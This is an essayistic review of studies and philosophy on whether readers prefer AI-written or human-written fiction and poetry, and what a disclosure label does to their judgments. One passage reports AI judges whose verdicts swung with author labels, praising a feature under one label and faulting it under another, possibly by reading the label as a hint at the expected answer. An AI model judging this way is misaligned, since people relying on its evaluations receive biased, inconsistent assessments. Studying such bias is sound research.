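One explanation is that trained readers notice more. All the readers had to justify their choices in writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that general readers mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, while trained readers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. GPT-4o's imitation of Tulathimutte compared some aimless weeks to an overcooked noodle and ended by explaining the point of the scene. All three trained readers preferred the human version, and two independently objected to the noodle comparison. In an interview for the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon lists over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and unearned smoothness among the things trained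 readers disliked.

This explanation, in its simplest form, doesn't fit the numbers. If general readers saw the same qualities less sharply, they would make the same choices less consistently, and their results would fall between those of trained readers and 50 percent. Instead, the groups were on opposite sides of 50 percent for prompted AI (27 percent for trained readers, 57 for general readers), and general readers were further from 50 after fine-tuning (70 percent, against 58 for trained readers). General readers must either be missing particular faults while still noticing the attractions, or be valuing something that trained readers don't.

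The fine-tuning reversal fits the idea of missed faults well. Trained readers had complained about clichés and explained endings, and they changed their verdict after fine-tuning reduced the clichés. General readers liked the less clichéd text even more, which counts against the idea that they only want the most familiar phrasing.

The second explanation is that the groups have different tastes. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five earlier datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and emotional variation, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from them. The readers fell into two clusters according to which features mattered most to them. Those in the mostly lay cluster gave weight to readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, while those in the mostly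 expert cluster gave more weight to variety of themes, rhythm and changes of feeling. Lay readers' favourites were easy to read but tended to have longer sentences and richer vocabulary.

The weakness of this evidence is that lay readers and experts read different stories. Business students judged film synopses by a small model, while critics compared GPT-4 with the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. A feature can only predict preferences if it varies among the stories someone reads, so some of the apparent difference between readers may come from the stories they were given. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both groups the same pairs. The reversal they found shows that the two groups' tastes overlap considerably, since both ended up favouring the fine-tuned text. But the remaining gap between 58 and 70 percent is too large to be due to chance, so if taste explains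 the disagreement, fine-tuning only reduced it.

Nobody tested whether general readers missed the clichés in the passage they chose or simply have a different taste. A simple test would be to show them the clichés and ask again. Readers who change their minds had missed something, while those who say they saw the clichés and don't mind them have a different taste.

The third explanation is that trained readers penalized text they suspected was AI-generated. The detection results seem to support this strongly. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts, 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the prompting condition, a trained reader had about a 69 percent chance of choosing an excerpt with a detection score of 0.1, but only a 31 percent chance of choosing one with a score of 0.9. For general readers, the chance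 rose from 44 to 56 percent between the same two scores.

However, much of this repeats the main result. Nearly all human excerpts scored close to 0 and prompted AI excerpts close to 1, so the score was almost a label for who wrote the text. After fine-tuning, so few excerpts scored high that the estimate for trained readers at 0.9 could lie anywhere from 37 to 89 percent.

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the share of each excerpt's words that belonged to clichés, using a list that Claude Opus 4.1 proposed and two of the researchers checked. Among trained readers, this share accounted for about 16 percent of the link between detectability and rejection before fine-tuning, and 1 percent afterwards. Adding two other features of style raised the figure before fine-tuning to only about 25 percent. Most of what put trained readers off therefore remains unmeasured, and suspicion could be part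 of it.

Fine-tuning can't show whether readers disliked the faults themselves or suspected a machine, because it removed the faults and the signs of a machine together. Some evidence suggests that suspicion wasn't the main cause. Pangram must have flagged at least about nine in ten of Claude's prompted excerpts, yet trained readers chose them more than twice as often as GPT-4o's, though people may find Claude harder to spot than a program does. The avid readers in the translation test preferred the human version without reliably identifying it. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) found that readers' ratings of Japanese haiku did not track whether they recognized the author correctly, although a reader who wrongly guesses that a machine wrote a poem can also penalize it.

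Missed faults probably explain a good part of the gap, because the trained readers made specific complaints and several picked out the same phrases. A difference in taste probably explains some of the rest. Suspicion is hard to rule out, particularly since these trained readers had written the competing excerpts and hoped to make a living from writing.

### Hume's judges, Mill's test and Bourdieu's objection

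Even if trained readers notice more, it isn't obvious that their preferences should count for more. Philosophers debated this question long before AI. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume began from the thought that taste is a feeling, and a feeling can't be false. Yet he thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. He proposed relying on the joint verdict of "true judges", people with good sense and delicate perception who have practiced, compared many works and freed themselves from prejudice.

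Hume explained delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

Trained readers complained about clichés, and a count confirmed that they were there, somewhat as the key confirmed that there was leather in the wine. But the key doesn't prove that leather makes wine worse, and a drinker who enjoys the taste isn't wrong about what is in the barrel.

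The usual objection to Hume is that his standard is circular, because it defines good books as the ones true judges admire and true judges as the people who admire good books. He has a partial reply, because we can check someone's practice, range of reading and freedom from prejudice without first deciding which books are good. The MFA readers do better on practice than on freedom from prejudice. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them after the experiment, some who learned they had preferred AI writing began to question their criteria, or to say that the value of writing lies in process and intention. That could be prejudice, or they could have discovered that their criteria had left something out. A harder question for Hume is why people who lack his judges' training should care what those judges enjoy.

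John Stuart Mill's test in *Utilitarianism* (1861) is closer to premise 2 because it ranks pleasures, and so concerns what is good for the person having them. Mill thought the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone who has experienced both decidedly prefers, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. This gives an untrained reader a reason to listen to experienced judges, who have tried both what the reader enjoys and what the reader is missing.

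Mill's test becomes circular if we disqualify experienced judges for preferring the lower pleasure. He suggested that people who give up the higher pleasures for the lower have already lost the capacity for the higher. If we say that about everyone who has read Eliot carefully and still prefers light verse, no vote could count against Eliot. The judges are also self-selected, because the people who persevere with difficult poetry are mostly those who liked it to begin with.

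In *Distinction* (1979), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used surveys of 1,217 people in 1960s France to show that taste followed education and social class. Admirers of Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* tended to be highly educated, while the *Blue Danube* waltz had a more popular following. He argued that cultivated taste marks a person's class because it takes leisure and schooling to acquire, and that people then mistake it for a natural gift.

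His argument has some force against the MFA readers, who were aged 25 to 35 and came from a small set of American programs. "Show, don't tell" was once the slogan of such programs, and one trained reader rejected an AI excerpt because it told where the human one showed. Their high agreement may therefore partly reflect shared schooling. But the origin of a taste doesn't settle whether it is good, and people can learn to notice real clichés at an expensive school. The general readers were all college-educated too, so class probably explains less of the gap here than it did in Bourdieu's France.

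A reader like those in Porter and Machery's experiment might find an AI poem clear and moving and a poem by Eliot obscure. Hume would say this reader isn't yet ready to judge Eliot, and he might be right. But his standard is for deciding which poem is better, while premise 2 is about which is better for this reader. Eliot's poem could be better and still be a poor choice for someone with ten minutes and no explanatory notes.

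Mill would say that the reader has experienced only one of the two pleasures. That seems correct, and it is the most serious problem for premise 2 in this case. The reader compared the pleasure of the AI poem with the frustration of not understanding Eliot, so the choice contains almost no information about what understanding Eliot would be like. A developer who trained a model on that choice would learn that clarity pleases people who are short of time, which is true and useful for many purposes.

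Bourdieu would warn the developer against simply replacing this reader's vote with a professor's. The professor knows what the poem offers someone with years of training, but not whether this reader would find it worth the effort. The same reader could best judge that after some help with the poem. They might come to love it, or understand it fully and still prefer the AI poem, and we can't tell which from a single blind choice.

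## How knowing the author changes the judgment

Someone who preferred an AI poem in a blind test may rate it lower after learning that a machine wrote it. This drop is the disclosure penalty, and it has two possible explanations. Prejudice against machines may have spoiled the reader's enjoyment of a poem they were right to like. Or the reader may have learned something relevant and corrected a choice made in ignorance. Only the second explanation weakens premise 2, because it means the reader formed the blind preference without knowing a fact that affects which work is better for them.

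To measure the penalty, researchers have to separate a text's qualities from readers' beliefs about its author. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University varied the two independently in a 2026 experiment with 1,682 adults. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that each person read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told some readers the true source and others a false one. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, and that a human label added about 3 percent.

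Suppose these effects add up, and a human story with an AI label scores 100 for quality. With its true label, the same story would score 103. An AI story would score 106 with its true label and 109 with a false one. The AI story would then lead by 6 points if both stories carried the same label, and by 3 if both were labeled honestly. The journal's publisher, quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), said that AI stories with a human label scored highest, which fits the top of this ranking. Three stories of each kind are too few to settle how AI fiction compares with human fiction. The estimate of the label's effect is more reliable, because it comes from comparing ratings of the same stories under different labels.

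Sears and Weisberg also asked about 900 other people to guess who had written what. They were right 39 percent of the time in one test and 52 percent in the other. In the preprint, *Bot or not*, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI guessed better, but self-declared expertise in fiction didn't help. Weisberg thinks people underestimate what a machine can do because they assume that creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience.

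An earlier experiment, described in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), found the opposite about the texts themselves. Haoran Chu, one of the researchers, said ChatGPT's stories were logical and coherent but less engaging than those written by people. Yet readers again gave lower ratings to stories labeled as AI-written, whoever had actually written them. The label's effect has been much more consistent across studies than the ranking of human and AI writing.

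### How stubborn the penalty is

Between March 2023 and June 2024, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people, trying to eliminate the penalty readers give to writing they are told is by AI. Participants rated poems and stories by ChatGPT for quality, creativity and enjoyment after being told that either an AI or a person had written them. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* gives the average penalty as 6.2 percent, which would lower a story's rating from 5 out of 7 to about 4.7.

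For the human label, the first experiment credited the text to "a poet", but several later ones credited it only to a participant in an earlier study. Readers still rated the text lower when it was credited to ChatGPT, so the penalty doesn't require comparison with a famous author.

In the first five experiments, Raj and his colleagues varied the writing itself, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. They tried first-person and third-person narration, poetry and prose, different emotional tones, and human, animal, alien and robot characters. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but no change to the writing reduced it consistently. Later they described the AI in more human terms or presented the work as a collaboration between a person and the AI, and Michigan Ross reports that nothing reliably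 helped.

Raj and his colleagues link the penalty to readers finding the machine's work less authentic and therefore less worthy of appreciation. That is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself. In one experiment, readers also rated the text on its humanness, emotional effect, meaningfulness, authenticity and apparent effort, and each of these five ratings could account for the whole penalty by itself. The ratings therefore probably all reflect one general impression, and readers who had come to dislike the story may have given it lower ratings on every question.

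*Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) gives a sharper measure by using choices instead of ratings. Haverals and Martin took thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote competing versions from a plain account of the incident and a short instruction such as "Rewrite the story as a science fiction version". Then 556 people saw pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the named style. They chose GPT-4's passage 55.3 percent of the time without author labels, 47.8 percent with correct labels and 61.5 percent with swapped labels, so swapping the labels raised its share by 13.7 percentage points.

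The Bradley-Terry formula makes it possible to compare the effect of the label with the effect of the text. Let $t$ be GPT-4's advantage from the text alone, and let $b$ be the bonus that a passage gets for carrying the human label. Then

$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{correct labels}) = \sigma(t - b), \qquad P(\text{AI} \mid \text{swapped labels}) = \sigma(t + b)$$

The two labelled results give $t \approx 0.19$ and $b \approx 0.28$. With no labels, the formula predicts that people would choose GPT-4's passage $\sigma(0.19)$ of the time, or about 54.7 percent, close to the actual 55.3. So the label behaved much like a fixed bonus. Because that bonus was larger than the difference between the texts, GPT-4's modest lead disappeared when people knew who wrote each passage.

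Part of that bonus may come from Queneau's name rather than from human authorship in general. The human label named him and his translator, and someone who knows that Queneau invented these exercises could reasonably expect his version to fit the style better. Haverals and Martin tried other wordings in follow-up experiments, but the judges in those experiments were AIs.

Those AI judges reacted to labels far more strongly than people did. Across 13 language models, the share choosing GPT-4's passage was 49.4 percent with no labels, 29.8 percent with correct labels and 64.1 percent with swapped labels, a swing of 34.3 points between correct and swapped. The same calculation gives a human-label bonus of about 0.72. In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the swing was still 25.8 points. Haverals and Martin also report that the AI judges could praise a feature of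 a passage under one label and criticize the same feature under the other. They suggest that the models absorbed a human bias from their training data. The models may also have treated the label as a hint about which answer the experimenters expected. Either way, developers comparing human and model writing have more reason to hide the source from AI judges than from human ones.

### When readers guess the author for themselves

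Most pictures and poems online have no label that anyone would trust, so people guess who made them. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines how these guesses relate to liking by reanalysing the AI Art Turing Test, an image quiz that Scott Alexander ran on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2024. In the quiz, 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and then named a favourite. The median respondent got 60 percent right, and the two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-generated.

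Of the 9,152 people who judged their own favourite picture, 76.6 percent thought a human had made it. Other people judged the same pictures human 54.6 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues controlled for both the person and the picture, because some respondents might say "human" more readily than others and some pictures might look human to everybody. Respondents were still 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human when it was their favourite. The link was positive for all 50 pictures and about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones.

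People who dislike AI art also mistook AI pictures for human work. They chose AI-generated favourites less often than the people most positive about AI art (47 percent against 60 percent), but they were more likely to believe that the AI pictures they chose were made by people. In every group, from the most hostile to the most enthusiastic, between about a third and two fifths of people chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it.

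The direction of the link is harder to establish. As with the poems, people may like a picture because they believe a human made it, or believe a human made it because they like it. Something they see in the picture, such as an apparent intention, could also produce both responses, or they may want their answers to be consistent. In the image quiz, people named their favourite after making all their guesses, so the results fit any of these explanations. In the poetry experiment by Porter and Machery, which Chen and colleagues also reanalysed, 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author. Each extra point out of seven went with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance of a "human" guess. This fits the idea that liking comes first, but readers could have silently guessed the author before rating the poem.

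Suppose people enjoy a picture more when they believe a human made it. In a blind comparison, an AI picture that passes for human work would benefit from that belief, and it would lose the benefit once viewers learned that an AI made it. The blind result would then reflect both how good the picture is and how well it passes for human work, which matter differently to a developer.

Negative book reviews show the same association. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 nonfiction Amazon bestsellers. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and it flagged 4.4 percent of the reviews. The rate was 35.1 percent for books about generative AI, but that was only 13 of 37 reviews. No other category exceeded 6 percent. Gardening came second, with complaints about AI-generated pictures and authors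 who didn't seem to exist.

Some of these reviewers meant the charge literally, and several readers of the same book would independently point to concrete evidence, such as pasted ChatGPT responses. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Reviewers who mentioned AI authorship complained considerably more about thin content and poor presentation than other critical reviewers did. Dibia's data can't show whether suspicion made these readers harsher or a bad book made them suspicious. The use of the term as an insult suggests that at least some readers suspected AI because the book disappointed them, much as people in the image quiz credited a human artist when an image delighted them.

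Suspicion may also have little effect on a book's overall reputation. The book that attracted the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

### Enjoyment, credit, trust and money

Readers who rate a text lower when it is labeled as AI-generated may enjoy it less, give its author less credit, trust the author less, or want to pay less for it. Evidence for one of these reactions isn't necessarily evidence for the others, since someone can be absorbed by a story and still think nobody deserves much praise for it.

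The evidence that AI labels reduce enjoyment is good if people report their enjoyment accurately. Raj and his colleagues asked about enjoyment separately from quality, and Sears and Weisberg's readers found stories less absorbing when the label named ChatGPT. But these experiments collected only self-reports, and someone who disapproves of AI might report less pleasure than they felt.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people's beliefs about who wrote a story affect what they do. GPT-4 wrote a short story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read the same story and a short biography of Brown. Half assumed that Brown had written it, and the researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had.

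The story stopped halfway through, as the professor began to answer a student's email. The researchers asked readers how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. They then drew a price at random, and readers who had offered at least that much paid it and read on. Readers had reason to answer honestly, because their offer affected whether they got the ending but not what they paid for it.

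The AI label lowered readers' assessment of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but it hardly changed their offers, which differed between the two groups by 0.2 cents, or about 1 percent, and by 0.04 minutes of typing. Readers who saw the label spent about 2 percent less time on the story, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When Abel and Johnson asked participants directly, 36.6 percent said they would pay more for human writing. Most of this group gave its greater meaning as a reason, and almost two thirds mentioned writers' livelihoods. This group rated the story half a standard deviation lower when it was labelled as AI-written rather than human-written, but offered practically the same amount of money to read its ending. Among people who said they valued both kinds of writing equally, the label had no clear effect on any outcome.

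The experiment was too small to show that the penalty has no effect on what readers will pay. Across all readers, an assessment one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. At that rate, a fall of 0.28 standard deviations should reduce offers by about 1.3 cents, but the reported statistics imply that the estimated effect on offers is uncertain by roughly two cents either way. Abel and Johnson can therefore rule out a large effect on payment, but not one this small.

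The timing of the offer also favours the AI. Readers were buying the end of a story they had already started, and people can want to know what the professor does next whatever they think of the author. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that the label might matter more when someone decides whether to begin a story. Readers also bought in private, so they could not show other people that they supported human writers. On the other hand, readers in the AI group did 19 percent more typing in the time they had agreed to work, which does not suggest dissatisfaction. They were also less likely to remember who had said a particular line, so they may have read less carefully.

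Sales figures don't yet show what readers would pay for novels labeled as using AI. Dibia cites a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues of 14,419 self-published novels, in which books with a lot of detected AI text reached commercial scale and took top sales ranks. None of these books disclosed the use of AI, so their sales show only that readers will pay for such novels without a label.

The effect on trust is clearer. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 people in Japan read texts such as an apology, a thank-you letter, an encyclopedia entry and a passage from a novel. They rated the supposed author, were told that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, and then rated the author again. GPT-4o had in fact written all the texts. Disclosure generally made the author seem less trustworthy,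 caring, competent and likable. Ratings fell most for social and personal writing, and fell less among people who knew more about AI.

Participants answered the same questions twice, with only the disclosure in between, so some may have guessed that their answers were supposed to change. That can't easily explain why the disclosure hurt judgments of letters most. In their comments, people mentioned a loss of sincerity, less effort by the author, and situations where using AI seemed out of place.

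The fall in perceived competence is also the result in these studies that comes closest to measuring credit. It is to be expected, because someone who wrote half of a letter has shown half as much skill at writing letters, and readers are right to adjust their opinion accordingly.

### Is the penalty a mistake?

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in connection with forgery. In 1937 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren produced *The Supper at Emmaus*, which a leading expert declared to be a masterpiece by Vermeer. A Rotterdam museum bought it, and visitors admired it until van Meegeren confessed in 1945. Alfred Lessing, in "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965), asked what the painting had lost, since not a brushstroke had changed. His answer was that it had lost nothing aesthetically. Applied to AI labels, the reasoning goes:

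1. The aesthetic quality of a work depends only on what people can perceive in it.
2. A label changes nothing that people can perceive in the work.
3. Therefore a label can't change the work's aesthetic quality.
4. Someone who lowers their rating because of a label is either making a mistake or rating something else.

Lessing thought a forgery lacks originality. Vermeer's style was original in the seventeenth century, but van Meegeren was imitating it in the twentieth. Lessing treated originality as a fact about the history of art, with no bearing on whether the picture is beautiful. On this view, a blind test is the ideal test of aesthetic quality because it removes everything irrelevant.

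The argument is most vulnerable at premise 2. Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) imagines a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* that bulge out from the wall in various ways. Picasso's flat picture would look cold and lifeless to these people, whereas we find it violent. The canvas is the same, so what people perceive in it must depend partly on what kind of thing they take it to be. Similarly, any one of Queneau's bus passages is a pointless anecdote as a short story but a good joke as the fortieth retelling.

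An AI label could change what a reader perceives by changing what kind of text the reader takes it to be. An odd word can look like a novelist's choice or a machine's malfunction, depending on who the reader thinks wrote it. But Walton thought that some categories are right for a work and others wrong, so a viewer who finds *Guernica* lifeless because they have put it in the wrong category is mistaken. Defenders of the penalty for AI-labeled work would still have to show that "text by a machine" is the right category for reading a ghost story, and that "ghost story" isn't enough.

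Denis Dutton rejected Lessing's starting point. In "Artistic Crimes" (1979) he argued that every work of art, even a painting or a poem, is the result of a performance. To appreciate a performance, we have to know what the performer achieved, which depends on the difficulties they faced and the means they had. A listener impressed by a pianist's speed on a recording will reconsider after learning that an engineer sped up the tape. The sound is the same, but the listener was admiring playing that never took place. If reading a poem also involves admiring what someone managed to do with words, then learning that an AI wrote it is relevant, and the reader's rating ought to change.

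Dutton's argument explains a loss of credit much better than a loss of enjoyment. In 2007 it emerged that celebrated recordings by the English pianist Joyce Hatto were really other pianists' recordings under her name. Critics withdrew their praise from Hatto and gave it to the people who had played, without having to decide that the music was worse. Similarly, a reader who learns that AI wrote a poem can withdraw credit from the supposed poet and still enjoy the poem, as people enjoy ballads and folk tales whose authors are unknown. Dutton could answer that a ballad still had an author, or many, and that we hear it as something people made. But an AI poem also draws on many people's writing, so his argument doesn't obviously imply that no achievement lies behind it.

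The penalty in Raj's experiments also fits Dutton's account less well than it first seems. Readers who rated ChatGPT lower than an unknown survey participant can't have been thinking of a great artistic achievement, although they may still have cared whether anyone had made an effort.

Premise 2 is about what is good for the audience. Lessing and Dutton were writing mainly about other questions, but Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), addresses this one directly. The machine could stimulate your brain to give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and from this he argued roughly as follows. If only experiences mattered to how well a life goes, a life in the machine would be at least as good as a real one that felt the same. It wouldn't be,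 because we want to do things and not just seem to do them. So some facts can make our lives better or worse without changing how they feel.

If that is right, we can't defend premise 2 by claiming that what readers don't know about an author can't affect them. Someone might find comfort in a memoir of grief because another person has been through the same thing. If a machine made up the memoir, that comfort depends on a false belief, and the reader doesn't have the company they thought they had.

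Nozick's argument relies heavily on people's refusal to enter the machine, which may have other causes. In "If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?" (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they had been in the machine all along and to say whether they would like to leave. Close to half preferred to stay. If contact with reality were what they valued, nearly everyone should have left, so some of the reluctance to enter the machine is probably reluctance to give up a familiar life. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because about half chose a reality they knew nothing about.

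Even if Nozick is right, his conclusion covers only some facts about how a work was made. Knowing that a book's typesetter was unhappy doesn't make the book worse for most readers. Someone who applies the experience machine argument to AI authorship needs a further premise, that this reader wants contact with another person from this text. The premise is very plausible for a letter or a memoir and hardly plausible for the title of a medical paper. It may or may not hold for a detective story.

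If the penalty for AI authorship is a considered judgment about human contact, it should be large for writing in which contact matters and small elsewhere, whereas a blanket dislike of AI should produce a similar penalty everywhere. Nakano and colleagues found the first pattern for trust and related impressions of the author, with a larger penalty for letters than for informational writing. Raj and his colleagues found something closer to the second for ratings of creative work. Changing human characters to robots, or the first person to the third, made no reliable difference to the penalty. But their texts were all short pieces from strangers, and may not have differed much in how strongly readers wanted a human author.

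Abel and Johnson found that the same story seemed less authentic, more predictable and less atmospheric to readers when it was labeled as AI-generated. The judgment about authenticity is fair, since a machine has no experience of being a professor. But valuing human authorship for its own sake gives readers no reason to find the plot more predictable. Walton's argument might justify the judgment about atmosphere, but the one about predictability looks like either an error or a general dislike that affected their other answers.

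A reader can also treat the label as evidence of quality instead of valuing authorship itself. If most AI stories someone has read were poor, it makes sense to expect little from the next one. That expectation is a good reason to skip a story but a weak reason to mark it down after reading it, because the text is better evidence. In Sears and Weisberg's experiment, the expectation would have been wrong.

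The penalty people give work labeled as AI-generated is partly a mistake, and how much depends on which judgment the label lowered. When people describe the same words differently because of a label, they are mostly wrong, and blind ratings are better. When they trust the sender of an apology less, or give less credit to someone who had a machine write it, they are responding to something true that a blind rating hides. Enjoyment is harder to classify because readers who enjoy a story less after learning its source do get less from it, even if the reason is a prejudice they would rather not have.

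A developer couldn't resolve this by labelling every output that raters compare, because a penalty that applies equally to all of them wouldn't change which one raters prefer. The size of the penalty also doesn't show which readers have a reason for it. To find out, somebody would have to ask readers whether they would want to know who wrote the story, and whether they stand by the lower rating after seeing that the words are the same.

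## Immediate preferences and what people endorse on reflection

Asking readers whether they stand by a rating assumes that their second answer can be better than their first. If it can, premise 2 is true only when a blind preference matches what the reader would say after thinking it over.

### One reader, one poem, four preferences

A revealed preference is what someone's behaviour, such as which poems they open and finish, suggests they want. A stated preference is what they say they want. An informed preference is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. A reflective preference is what they would endorse after information, experience and time to think.

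Suppose Ines subscribes to an app that sends her poems, and it sends her a short rhymed elegy for a father, written by a language model. She reads it four times, which suggests that she wants more poems like it. In the app's survey she asks for difficult modern poetry, partly because she would like to be the sort of person who reads it. If she knew that the elegy wasn't about a real death, she would ask for elegies by people who had lost a father. After a year of reading plenty of each kind, she might decide that she wants fewer poems but would like to keep the elegy, whoever wrote it.

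The app would do something different under each of these four preferences. They also don't all favor AI or all oppose it. Knowing the author counts against the elegy, but a year of reading restores the preference for it.

A rater's choice between two texts is closer to a stated preference than a revealed one, because the rater gives nothing up by choosing and may never read either text again. Developers still tend to treat it as a revealed preference.

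Some evidence favors trusting people's choices over what they say they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. An agent given only a person's choices correctly predicted 74 percent of that person's later choices, while one given only the written instructions predicted 71 percent. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. When people judged which agent represented them better, they did about as well as chance.

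But Ellis and Huang scored the agents against more choices of the same kind, made in the same way, so an agent that copied a person's mistakes would score well. Their result shows that choices predict further choices, which is consistent with premise 2. It doesn't show whether people would endorse those choices on reflection.

### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of how people can favor some of their own desires over others, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire. Frankfurt called a second-order desire a "second-order volition" when a person wants a particular desire to be the one they act on.

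An addict who hates being addicted wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and wants to act on the second desire. If the addict takes the drug anyway, the choice reveals a real desire, but one the addict would gladly be rid of. Frankfurt contrasted this with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want to act on it.

Readers who wish they enjoyed different books may or may not want to spend their time reading them. Someone who finishes a third easy story at midnight may wish they had been drawn to a novel instead. A model trained on what this reader finishes would reinforce the desire they are trying to escape. Another reader might want to enjoy Eliot out of curiosity, without wanting to spend their evenings reading him. Sending that reader Eliot every day would misinterpret what they want.

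Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that second-order desires are just more desires, so it's unclear why they should count as what the person really wants. Frankfurt had suggested that someone can identify so decisively with a desire that no further question arises. That explains how the questioning might end, but the person could still settle on the wrong desire. A reader's wish to love difficult novels may come from the class anxiety Bourdieu described, and it deserves as much scrutiny as a taste for easy ones.

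### What a better-informed self would want

Richard Brandt proposed a way to scrutinize both, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called it cognitive psychotherapy, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Take something the person wants.
2. Have the person picture the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, at moments when those facts could affect the desire.
3. Don't influence the person by prestige, praise, blame, reward or punishment.
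4. If the desire survives, it is rational. If it fades, it isn't.

For someone who prefers an AI poem to one by Eliot, the facts might include who wrote each poem, what Eliot's allusions refer to, and how often the model has used the same closing image. Step 3 forbids telling the reader that Eliot is a great poet, so Brandt's procedure is fairer to the AI poem than most literature classes would be. Its main weakness is that a desire can survive just because it is hard to change. Someone may still crave something after picturing every fact against it, and we wouldn't ordinarily call that craving rational.

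Peter Railton, in "Moral Realism" (1986), replaced the therapy with an adviser:

1. Start with a person as they are.
2. Imagine the same person with complete knowledge of their own body, mind, history and circumstances, unlimited powers of imagination, and no errors in reasoning about means and ends.
3. Ask what this improved version would want the original to want, if they were about to be in the original's position again.
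4. That is what is good for the original.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

Because of the third step, Railton's account has no built-in bias towards difficult poetry. An adviser who understood every line of *The Waste Land* might love it and still want the original reader, who has ten minutes on a train and no notes, to read the AI poem. In Railton's terms, premise 2 is the claim that a reader's blind choice matches what this adviser would choose for them.

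### Whether such an adviser is possible

David Sobel, in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), doubted that anyone could compare all the lives a person might lead. The adviser would need to know what living each life is like, which a description can't fully convey. But some lives depend on ignorance of the others. An adviser who remembers a career in New York can't know what it is like to grow up Amish without knowing the alternatives. We could imagine wiping the adviser's memory after each life and restoring everything at the end, but it isn't clear that the adviser could then compare the lives fairly.

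The same thing happens on a small scale with books. Nobody who knows who the murderer is can read a detective story as if they didn't. A writing program graduate who has read about a racing heart in hundreds of student stories can't easily recover what it was like to read about one for the first time. This is also a problem for Mill's test, which relies on judges who have experienced both pleasures.

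In "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), Connie Rosati objects that the adviser might lack authority. Learning so much would change the adviser's character, including what they notice, fear and find funny, so the original person might have no particular reason to follow their advice. If simple rhymes comfort me and my adviser can no longer stand them, I could fairly treat the advice as a stranger's.

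Both objections are powerful against comparing whole lives, but choosing between poems requires much less. We'd want to know whether this reader would stick with a choice after rereading the poems, reading some notes and learning who wrote them. People go through changes like these all the time and remain recognizably themselves. Still, the objections suggest that the more reflection would change a reader, the less reason the reader has now to accept the conclusions they would reach. A general reader therefore has more reason to accept the choice they would make after a month with helpful notes than the one they would make after two years of graduate school.

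Another worry is that what people endorse on reflection may depend on how they come to reflect. A reader may come to love Eliot with an enthusiastic teacher but never read him again with a bored one. David Velleman raised a related problem for Brandt in 1988. The same facts can move us differently in words and in pictures, and Brandt's procedure doesn't specify which to use.

If most reasonable ways of reflecting lead a reader to the same verdict, it doesn't matter much which one they use. If they don't, there may be no fact about which poem the reader would "really" prefer, and in that case the best a developer can do is leave the choice to the reader. We can also rule out some ways of reflecting, such as those that rely on lies or pressure, without knowing what verdict they would produce.

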